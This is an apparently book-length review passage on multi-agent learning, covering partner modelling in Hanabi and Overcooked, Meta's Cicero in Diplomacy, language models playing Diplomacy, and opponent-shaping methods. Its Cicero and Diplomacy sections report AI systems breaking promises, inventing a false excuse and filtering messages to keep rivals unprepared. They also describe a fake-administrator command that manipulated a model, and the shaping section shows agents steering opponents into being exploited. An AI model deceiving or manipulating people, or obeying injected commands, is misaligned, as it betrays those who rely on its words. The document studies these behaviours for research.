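Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far Hanabi players go beyond the literal content of hints. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then compared the average of these chances with the actual failure rate.

| Players | Failures expected from literal content | Actual failures |
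|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People with an AI partner (people's plays only) | 39.1% | 22.7% |
| Off-belief agents, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Off-belief agents, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

The human pairs played on a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on conventions less. Level-5 agents take nearly as many literal risks as these pairs and fail even less often, but their modest scores with the human-imitating bot suggest that the agents don't use the same conventions.

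People misread unfamiliar partners too. When players in human pairs played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed only 22% of the time, compared with the 68% expected from the hints' literal content. People who did this with an AI partner failed 84% of the time, compared with an expected 72%, perhaps because they read meaning into hints that had none. The AI's way of choosing hints also made a large difference. People failed on 34% of their plays with a program that didn't account for how they would interpret its hints, and on 14% with one that did.

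### Partner models that nobody designed

Other-play and off-belief learning both fix a policy before the game begins, so the agent can't learn about its particular partner. Hu and colleagues point out that people adapt to each other and invent conventions as they play. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would learn to adapt in this way simply because adapting earned more reward.

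The agent was a recurrent network that carried a memory of 128 numbers from one time step to the next. Unlike ToMnet, it had no component for modelling others, and no part of its training objective was about its partner. It earned reward for delivering soup in Overcooked and, early in training, some reward for intermediate cooking steps.

The agent's partners could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The researchers varied how long each partner had to wait between actions in each job. For example, a partner with waits of 1 and 9 steps prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly. The agent met a different partner in each episode and was not told how fast that partner did each job. But it could order the partner to switch jobs at any time, so it could make more soup by working out which job the partner did faster.

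In five small kitchens with new combinations of speeds, the agent made more soup overall than a network without memory or a recurrent network that had trained with a single partner. It was also better at assigning partners to the work they did faster.

To find out what the agent remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from weighted sums of the numbers in the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner.

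In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and the new partner was the reverse. The agent had experienced such switches in training, at unpredictable moments in about half of the episodes. Its rate of soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. The agent's memory also came to resemble that of agents that had worked with the second type of partner from the start.

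The third experiment used "blind" agents, which observed only their own position, their direction and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and ranged from flawless to completely random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. A blind agent presumably has to judge its partner by the effects of its actions, such as whether a pot the agent reaches already contains onions. Memory and varied training helped, but soup counts are less direct evidence of a partner model than the probes are.

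The most informative comparison was with agents that trained with the full range of partners but could not give orders. Instead, each partner changed jobs halfway through, so the agent could see it do both. Probes predicted the partners' speeds much less accurately from these agents' memories than from those of agents that had the same range of partners and could give orders. They were even less accurate than probes of agents that had trained with a single partner.

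### What the probes leave open

A network may not use the information a probe finds in it. The agents trained with one partner never had any reason to tell partners apart, yet probes could read partners' speeds from their memories fairly well. A recurrent network that tracks recent events in the kitchen will hold traces of how quickly its partner works, whether or not it needs them.

The agent's own orders may also have made the probes more accurate. An agent that has decided to keep its partner on ingredients probably stores that decision in its memory, and it tends to decide this when the partner is fast at ingredients. A probe could therefore often get the partner's speed right just by detecting the decision. Agents that couldn't give orders had no such decision to detect, so the gap in probe accuracy between the two groups may overstate the difference in how well they modelled their partners.

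The probes were trained and tested on different episodes with the same 46 partners. The results therefore show that the memory distinguishes these partners, but not that a probe could infer a new partner's speed from it.

The switch experiment is better evidence that the agent uses what it remembers, because the agent's orders changed along with its memory. But an agent that simply moved its partner to the other job whenever soup production slowed would also recover, and it would only have to remember how production was going. To separate these explanations, researchers could copy the memory from an episode with a fast server into an episode with a slow one and see whether the agent gives the wrong orders. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, in which an agent starts with the memory of an earlier episode with the same partner.

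### Partners of an unfamiliar kind

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of adaptation is fragile. The researchers tested in-context learning, where a network adapts from the history of an interaction without changing its weights. They recorded agents learning to cook with 80 partners in a harder version of Overcooked, and trained sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, on about 150 million steps of these recordings. The training partners had all learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules.

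The models barely improved over 100 episodes with the same partner. Two of them averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points in familiar kitchens, and an agent that moved at random averaged 7.4. These averages depend heavily on the partner, because the most capable test partner could cook alone and earned 35 to 40 points in four of the six kitchens even when paired with the random agent. The two models failed most clearly in a wide kitchen with the least capable partner, where they scored −18.0 and −23.4 because wrong deliveries lose points. The random agent scored zero there. Longer histories, larger models and information about the partner's actions did not consistently improve results.

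Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents had an easier task in at least one respect. Their test partners did the same two jobs as the training partners, only at different speeds, whereas Jing and colleagues' test partners worked in ways the models had never seen. The agents also learned by trial and error, while the sequence models learned from recordings. But imitating recordings can't be the whole problem, because a third model that learned to maximise reward from the same data did no better, averaging 8.3.

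Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single network trained with many partners tends to learn a compromise strategy that works tolerably with all of them. Their system groups its training partners by how well they cooperate with one another and trains a specialist to work with each group. It also trains a network for each group to predict a partner's next subgoal, such as picking up an onion, and a general network to make the same prediction across all groups. During a game, it compares each group network's predictions with the general network's and uses the specialist for the group whose predictions match best.

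This system did at least as well as the single network in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the players' view was limited. It is a learned version of the type-based reasoning in the rock-paper-scissors example and should have the same weakness when a partner fits none of the groups. The experiment barely tested this, because the test partners were new but came from the same training method. Inferring intentions may not be essential, since predicting button presses instead of subgoals lowered the score only slightly.

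*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) sorts recorded Hanabi games into conventions, trains a specialist for each, and then trains one agent to work with all the specialists. Training took fewer than 6 billion frames, compared with 20 billion or more for off-belief learning, and in a preliminary test the agent did about as well with people as the level-4 off-belief learning agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) blocks parts of the game during training so that agents meet many kinds of imperfect partner. It also reports good results with people.

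Language models are prepared differently, because their training text includes descriptions of human conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 of them on Hanabi and found that further training on recorded games brought a small open model to the level of strong commercial reasoning models.

### Power over the partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge when an agent can influence its partner. Their other results suggest a broader condition, that the partner's abilities must affect what the agent should do. When the researchers made the agent faster, it needed less help and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. The blind agents couldn't assign jobs, but they could still take over ingredients from an incompetent partner, and they did much better with memory than without. Similarly, an opponent model was of little use in Petran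 and Edelkamp's food race when food was plentiful.

An agent that assigns its partner's work has a particularly strong reason to learn about the partner, because nearly every instruction it gives depends on what the partner is good at. If a probe finds little information about partners in an agent that works beside them, the same network might still learn a great deal about them when trained to assign their work, so researchers would have to probe it in that role.

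In Overcooked, this knowledge benefits both sides because they share the reward. If the agent earned points only for soups it delivered itself, it could use the same memory to decide which partners to keep on ingredients, even those who were better at serving. No experiment here tested that. The partners also obeyed every order automatically, so the agent had no reason to learn what they believed or wanted. A person can refuse, so an agent that needs a person's help has to work out what that person would agree to.

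## Cicero in Diplomacy: predicting human players and talking to them

The partners in the Overcooked experiments carried out every order, but players in the board game Diplomacy help each other only if they expect to gain from it. Seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions, and a player who gets 18 wins outright. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. Then all players submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. If attack and defence have equal support, usually nobody moves, so a player without allies makes little progress. Players therefore trade promises of support, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep them.

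Cicero, a program built by Meta, was the first to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero has to predict people while talking to them in English, and that what it says changes what they do.

### Why neither self-play nor imitation is enough

Self-play's guarantee in two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to Diplomacy. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version without messages, but it did poorly in games with several human players because it had learned norms that its potential allies didn't share. Messages make the problem worse because self-play agents tend to invent private codes, as they did in Hanabi.

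The obvious alternative is to train a network to imitate people. Meta had records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of them with messages, but a network trained on such records can learn to predict moves from messages that usually accompany an agreement, even when there is no agreement. In one position, Bakhtin and colleagues found that their imitation network gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, and the probability of Belgium rose to 85%, although England had not agreed to anything. People rarely send such a message in human games unless there is a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat the message as evidence of one, and any player could exploit this.

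### piKL: between habit and advantage

Cicero's planning method, piKL, combines imitation with the pursuit of a high score. It assumes that each player i chooses the policy πᵢ that maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The anchor policy τᵢ is the imitation network's prediction of what a person would do. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ departs from the anchor, and λ sets the penalty for departing. The best policy under this rule gives each action a the probability

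πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp(Qᵢ(a) / λ)

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score from that action. Suppose people in a certain position support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking would raise the player's expected share of the final score by 2 percentage points.

| λ | Predicted probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 65% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

The higher λ is, the closer piKL's predictions are to players' habits, and the further they are from whatever would benefit the players most. Each player's best policy depends on the others', so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

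*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob et al., 2021) tested the method on 226 human games without messages. With λ at 0.1, it predicted people's moves as accurately as imitation alone and played much better. Even at 0.001, it predicted people's moves better than planning without an anchor, and it also scored higher.

Cicero has no measure of how calculating a given person is, so each time it repeats the calculation it draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it rescales to suit the position. The values represent different types of player, from habitual to opportunistic. This method comes from Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Diplodocus could still innovate despite being anchored to human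 play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets.

### One turn, from prediction to message

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England. Cicero has just proposed a truce that would free England to attack Russia and France to attack Italy. England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic.

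Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. The imitation network reads the board, recent orders and the conversation, and outputs likely actions for each player. Cicero then runs piKL for France and England as a pair, because the other players haven't seen this conversation. It predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It makes a separate prediction for each of the other players in the same way, then combines the predictions, allowing for deals those players may have made in private.

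Cicero then chooses its own orders by looking for the best response to the combined prediction, with a small bonus for orders that fit what it has said. Here it sends the fleet back and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

These orders become half of the intent, the plan that will guide Cicero's next message. For the other half, Cicero picks the action that would help France most from those England is reasonably likely to take. A language model trained on human Diplomacy messages then takes this intent as part of its input and writes a message to England.

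Filters check each draft before Cicero sends it. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, such as references to impossible moves, and rejected about half the drafts in the live games. Another filter rejects a draft if reading it would make Cicero's planned orders noticeably harder to predict. For example, if Cicero plans to withdraw the fleet, the filter should reject a promise to keep it in place. A third filter compares drafts by their likely effect on the recipient.

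Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. If England had replied with hostility, Cicero would have predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked Edinburgh. If England had demanded that France also vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero would have withdrawn the fleet but kept its armies on the coast. Cicero estimates what a person would probably do after such a conversation and whether that person would gain by doing something else, but it has no separate method for detecting lies in incoming messages.

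### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022 without telling its opponents that they were playing a program. Negotiations lasted five minutes a turn. Over 40 games, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4% (an equal share would be 14.3%). It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

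Nobody in the league identified Cicero as a program, although one player voiced a suspicion after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide its mistakes, and suggest that slower games with more detailed negotiation would be harder for it.

### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning kept Cicero's messages "largely honest and helpful". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further, reporting that Cicero's creators had intentionally removed its ability to lie. After reading transcripts of the games, Park and colleagues (2023) called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. Meta's team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, had already written that Cicero might change a plan after discussing it, but "does not intentionally lie".

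The way Meta trained the language model supports part of this defence. Human players lie, so a model trained to match their messages to their real moves would have learned to write "I won't attack Belgium" when the plan was to attack it. Meta instead labelled each message with the moves its sender appeared to promise. To produce the labels, it trained another network on games after removing the 5% of turns most likely to involve lies. The language model therefore learned to write messages that match the plan it receives. During play, that plan contained the orders Cicero intended to give at that moment.

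Cicero's messages did not always match its plans. In a sample of 1,013 messages from an early version, annotators found 20 that contradicted the plan behind them, and the filter for such contradictions caught 65% of these. Messages could also discuss later turns, but the planner supplied the intent only for the current turn. The intent for later turns came from a network that imitates people, so a promise about next year had no plan behind it.

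Cicero also needed little expected gain to break a promise about the current turn. When it chose its own orders, it added λ · log τ(a) to the expected score of each action, where τ(a) is the probability the imitation network gave that action and λ was only 0.003. Suppose that after a conversation the network gives 90% to the promised move and 1% to a betrayal. The betrayal is then worthwhile if it raises Cicero's expected share of the score by more than 0.003 × ln(90), or about 1.35 percentage points. This calculation mostly left out the trust Cicero could lose by breaking a promise. The network that estimates scores doesn't take messages as input, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't consider how its dialogue would affect relationships over the rest of the game.

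In one of Park and colleagues' examples, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. A change of plan explains both, since Cicero made a new plan after every message and had no step for warning players who were relying on the old one. But both examples contradict Meta's stronger claim, as Park and colleagues report it, that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally. Its planner attacked allies whenever the gain exceeded the small penalty. When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. The language model that wrote this answer had no access to the planner's reasons, so the answer is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked.

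In the most serious example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would help defend that sea, and then told Germany that England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise. That inference would be sound for a person, but Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each player. These machines worked independently, with slightly outdated information about the other conversations, so they could hold different plans at the same time. The promise was also conditional on a future invasion, and the link between Cicero's words and plans was weakest in such cases. The intent behind the message to England could show whether Cicero was planning to invade when it sent the message, but the transcript alone can't.

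In a third kind of case, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The defence based on Cicero's plans doesn't apply to this plainly false statement, because those plans contained only moves on the board. The language model was imitating the small talk of human players. Meta had blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to produce such inventions, but that didn't prevent this one.

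The third filter is the clearest case of Cicero using its model of a player to influence that player, though neither side says much about it. In sensitive situations, Cicero compared eight drafts, predicted how the recipient would respond to each one, and discarded the three that were worst for its own plan. A draft that warned England of a coming attack would score badly. The filter's main effect was probably to keep Cicero quiet about hostile plans, but it could also have favoured an accidental falsehood that the other filters had missed. Choosing messages this way to keep a victim unprepared is manipulation, even if everything in them is true.

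### Persuasion or tactics?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games with people who knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of them. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. The researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the negotiations and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

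| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. They also broke more commitments than Cicero did, although the figures for broken commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the automatic detector flagged were real. The detector compared specific moves with the most recent messages, so it would have missed a betrayal that built up over a long conversation, like the one in the North Sea.

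People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five from one another. They also lied to Cicero more often, marking 5.3% of their messages to it as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). Knowing that a program was in the game may have changed how they treated it, so these rates might not apply to the 2022 league.

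To measure the value of talking, Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies that sent meaningful messages averaged at most 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more centres. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

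The evidence for Cicero's superior tactics is strong, but May's remark goes too far. Copies of Cicero already predict each other well from the board, so they have less to gain from talking than people do. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in the league with those it would have given before any conversation. Talking helped it coordinate with people, raising the number of support moves it successfully coordinated with another player from 2.1 to 2.6 a game, though people managed 3.5 with each other. Neither study tested a silent Cicero against people who could still talk among themselves, so neither shows how many of its wins depended on its messages.

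### General-purpose language models at the table

Cicero needed a planner and training on years of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) instead gave ordinary language models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves, with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Kimi-K2 second with 40.6, while the weakest model scored 29.4. These scores can't be compared with Cicero's because the games included no people, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

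Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with a prompt that urged it to attack. Negotiation may have restrained o3, the strongest model. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

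They also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%.

| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
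| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, with models breaking the promises that would most restrict them. But incompetence would produce a similar pattern, because a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a precisely written order. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. The judges compared promises only with orders, so they couldn't distinguish a lie from a change of plan or a mistake. The models kept private diaries, and comparing each promise with the diary entry from the same moment would help to tell the three apart.

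*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by using small games with known payoffs instead of Diplomacy. Players publicly announce a move and then choose one, so researchers can identify every case in which breaking a promise would raise someone's payoff, and whose. Frontier models readily broke promises for their own gain in these games.

Duffy and colleagues also measured how well lies work on another model. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies improved a power's attitude in 11% of attempts, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little effect. A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to obey Turkey, worked in 31%. This command relies on a language model's tendency to follow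 instructions, regardless of what the model wants or believes about the game. The researchers supplied the trick, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would have discovered it.

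## Agents that shape how others learn: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When Cicero considered breaking a promise, its planner mostly left out how the other players would treat it afterwards. An opponent-shaping agent, by contrast, chooses its behaviour to steer what the other agent learns. Researchers usually test such agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners reliably do badly.

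### Why two naive learners end up defecting

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used a version of the game with these points per round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

An agent that cooperates loses 1 point, whatever its partner does, and the partner gains 2 points. Two cooperators therefore do better than two defectors. But an agent gets its point back only if cooperating now makes its partner more likely to cooperate later.

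Each agent remembers only the previous round, so its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A point in the next round counts for 0.96 of a point now. If the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 0.96 × 2 points times the increase in the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round. The agent gains overall only if the partner is at least 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects.

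Learners start with random policies, which rarely react that strongly. Each one finds that defecting earns more and shifts towards it, which makes the other's cooperation even harder to win. An agent could escape by reciprocating more, since that would give its partner a reason to cooperate. But a naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so it doesn't account for the benefit of changing that policy. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly the score for constant defection.

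### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, adds the missing effect. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, which is the gradient ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it will have after the opponent's next learning step:

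V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η, the look-ahead rate, is the size of the step that the agent expects the opponent to take. For a small step, a first-order approximation is accurate enough:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The agent then calculates how this sum changes with θ₁. Its policy affects both factors of the last term, but Foerster and colleagues keep only the effect on the opponent's step, because that is the part that shapes the opponent. The agent's update becomes

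change in θ₁ ∝ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive update. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the opponent's update. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains if the opponent cooperates more, and the opponent learns to cooperate more if the agent's cooperation depends on the opponent's. The product of these two derivatives therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity.

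Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points a round. Most learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, which *AI Finds A Way* says surprised the researchers. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. The figure for naive learners probably reflects constant defection, which partly matches tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat also defects after a defection. Their average score rules out the possibility that a fifth of naive pairs cooperated.

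Predicting the opponent's next step is not enough to get this result. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) also tested LookAhead, an older method that predicts and responds to that step without trying to influence it, and found that LookAhead agents mostly defected.

Basic LOLA requires the opponent's exact policy parameters, which a real agent would seldom have. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them by fitting a model to the opponent's observed moves. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.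 Naive learners took whatever coin they could reach.

### When both agents expect the other to give way

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher and colleagues illustrate the danger with two riders on a tandem who face opposite ways. They pedal with force x and y, and lose points if their efforts clash, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their returns are

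V₁ = −(x + y)² + 2x and V₂ = −(x + y)² + 2y

The first rider's gradient is 2 − 2(x + y), so naive learners stop changing when x + y = 1. If both riders use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the first rider's gradient gains an extra term. The first rider's return changes by −2(x + y) for each unit of y, and each extra unit of x lowers the second rider's gradient by 2, so the extra term is 0.1 × (−2)(x + y) × (−2), or 0.4(x + y). The riders now stop changing when 2 − 2(x + y) + 0.4(x + y) = 0, which gives x + y = 1.25.

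If the riders pedal equally hard, each now earns −1.25² + 1.25, or about −0.31, while naive riders earn zero. Each rider pedals harder because a naive partner would respond by easing off, but the partner is pedalling harder for the same reason. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, weakens the shaping term when it opposes LookAhead's update too strongly, and shrinks it toward zero near a point where naive learners would settle. With this method, the riders returned to x + y = 1, and agents still learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

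Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, corrected the false assumption itself. They looked for a pair of learning steps, f₁ and f₂, that are each right about the other:

f₁ = η ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)] and f₂ = η ∇₂[V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)]

COLA trains neural networks to output steps that satisfy both equations. Willi and colleagues proved that agents can miss the naive learners' resting points even when their assumptions are consistent, although many researchers had suspected that the false assumption caused the arrogance. In the tandem game, agents that follow one solution of the equations settle at about 1.17.

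| Outcome with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 | x + y | Return to each rider if x = y |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Naive learners | 1 | 0 |
| COLA | 1.17 | −0.20 |
| LOLA | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| LOLA with the ignored effect put back | 1.33 | −0.44 |

COLA thus reduces the overshoot but does not eliminate it. Its clearest advantage is stability, since it converged at look-ahead rates where LOLA did not. In the prisoner's dilemma at a high look-ahead rate, it reached nearly the best possible joint score by playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat.

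*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) introduces POLA to address a different fault in LOLA: its updates depend on a neural network's internal weights as well as its behavior. When two networks behaved identically but had different weights, one LOLA update made them behave quite differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents built from neural networks often learned to defect, although LOLA agents that used a simple table of probabilities learned tit-for-tat. The problem is worse for an agent that has to guess its opponent's network from the opponent's moves, because many sets of weights fit the same moves.

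POLA therefore measures the size of a learning step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. The agent picks the new policy that maximises its return after the opponent's response, minus a penalty for the distance between its old and new policies. With practical approximations of this rule, neural-network agents learned to reciprocate much more reliably. Opponent models fitted to observed moves worked almost as well as direct access to the opponent's policy. Zhao and colleagues note that POLA still makes the inconsistent assumption that COLA removes, so it does not solve the problem in the tandem game.

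### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA and its refinements calculate derivatives of an assumed learning rule, and basic LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes methods that avoid both limitations by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. In M-FOS, an outer agent chooses the policy that an inner agent will use in the next episode. The opponent learns between episodes, and the outer agent receives the total reward from all of them. By trial and error, the outer agent can find behaviour that increases its reward several opponent updates later. SHAPER combines the inner and outer agents into a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes.

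Another method, Advantage Alignment, builds reciprocity into the agent's objective. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. In the formula given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agent i learns to choose actions with a high value of

Aᵢ + βγ · (discounted sum of i's past advantages) · Aⱼ

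where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the second term favours actions that help agent j, and if it has gone badly, actions that hurt j. With more agents, the formula adds a term for each. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) steers an opponent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters, but in games with hidden roles its success depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future returns.

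Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the trial-and-error approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. The prompt described the game and the previous round, and the model replied with a single token, such as C or D. One player was a naive learner that updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other was the shaper, whose prompt also included a running count of outcomes over five episodes. It updated its weights only after all five, to raise its total reward, so it could learn from how its behaviour affected the opponent's learning.

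| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with altered reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, and then held steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating. Late in training it cooperated even less, until it was taking almost as much as the game allows. New shapers trained against opponents with different starting habits did about equally well. Giving a naive learner a similar running summary did not turn it into a shaper.

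In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer for a player who doubts that the other will hunt the stag. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, whereas every pair with a shaper settled on stags. The shaper was as selfish as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt its best outcome was also its opponent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led its opponent to mutual cooperation only after the researchers changed its reward to make that its best outcome.

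These results come from one small model that could choose between two moves and could not negotiate. The tests paired each shaper with the opponent it had trained alongside, so they don't show that it could steer an opponent it hadn't trained with. The opponent also kept updating its weights during the interaction. A language model with fixed weights can't be steered this way, though one that keeps training on its own conversations might be.

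### Extortion, and going beyond it

The opponent's 0.10 points are surprising, because always defecting would have earned it at least 1 point a round. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that the shaper earned more than any extortion strategy could. Extortion strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, make cooperation the opponent's most profitable choice while taking the larger share of the gains.

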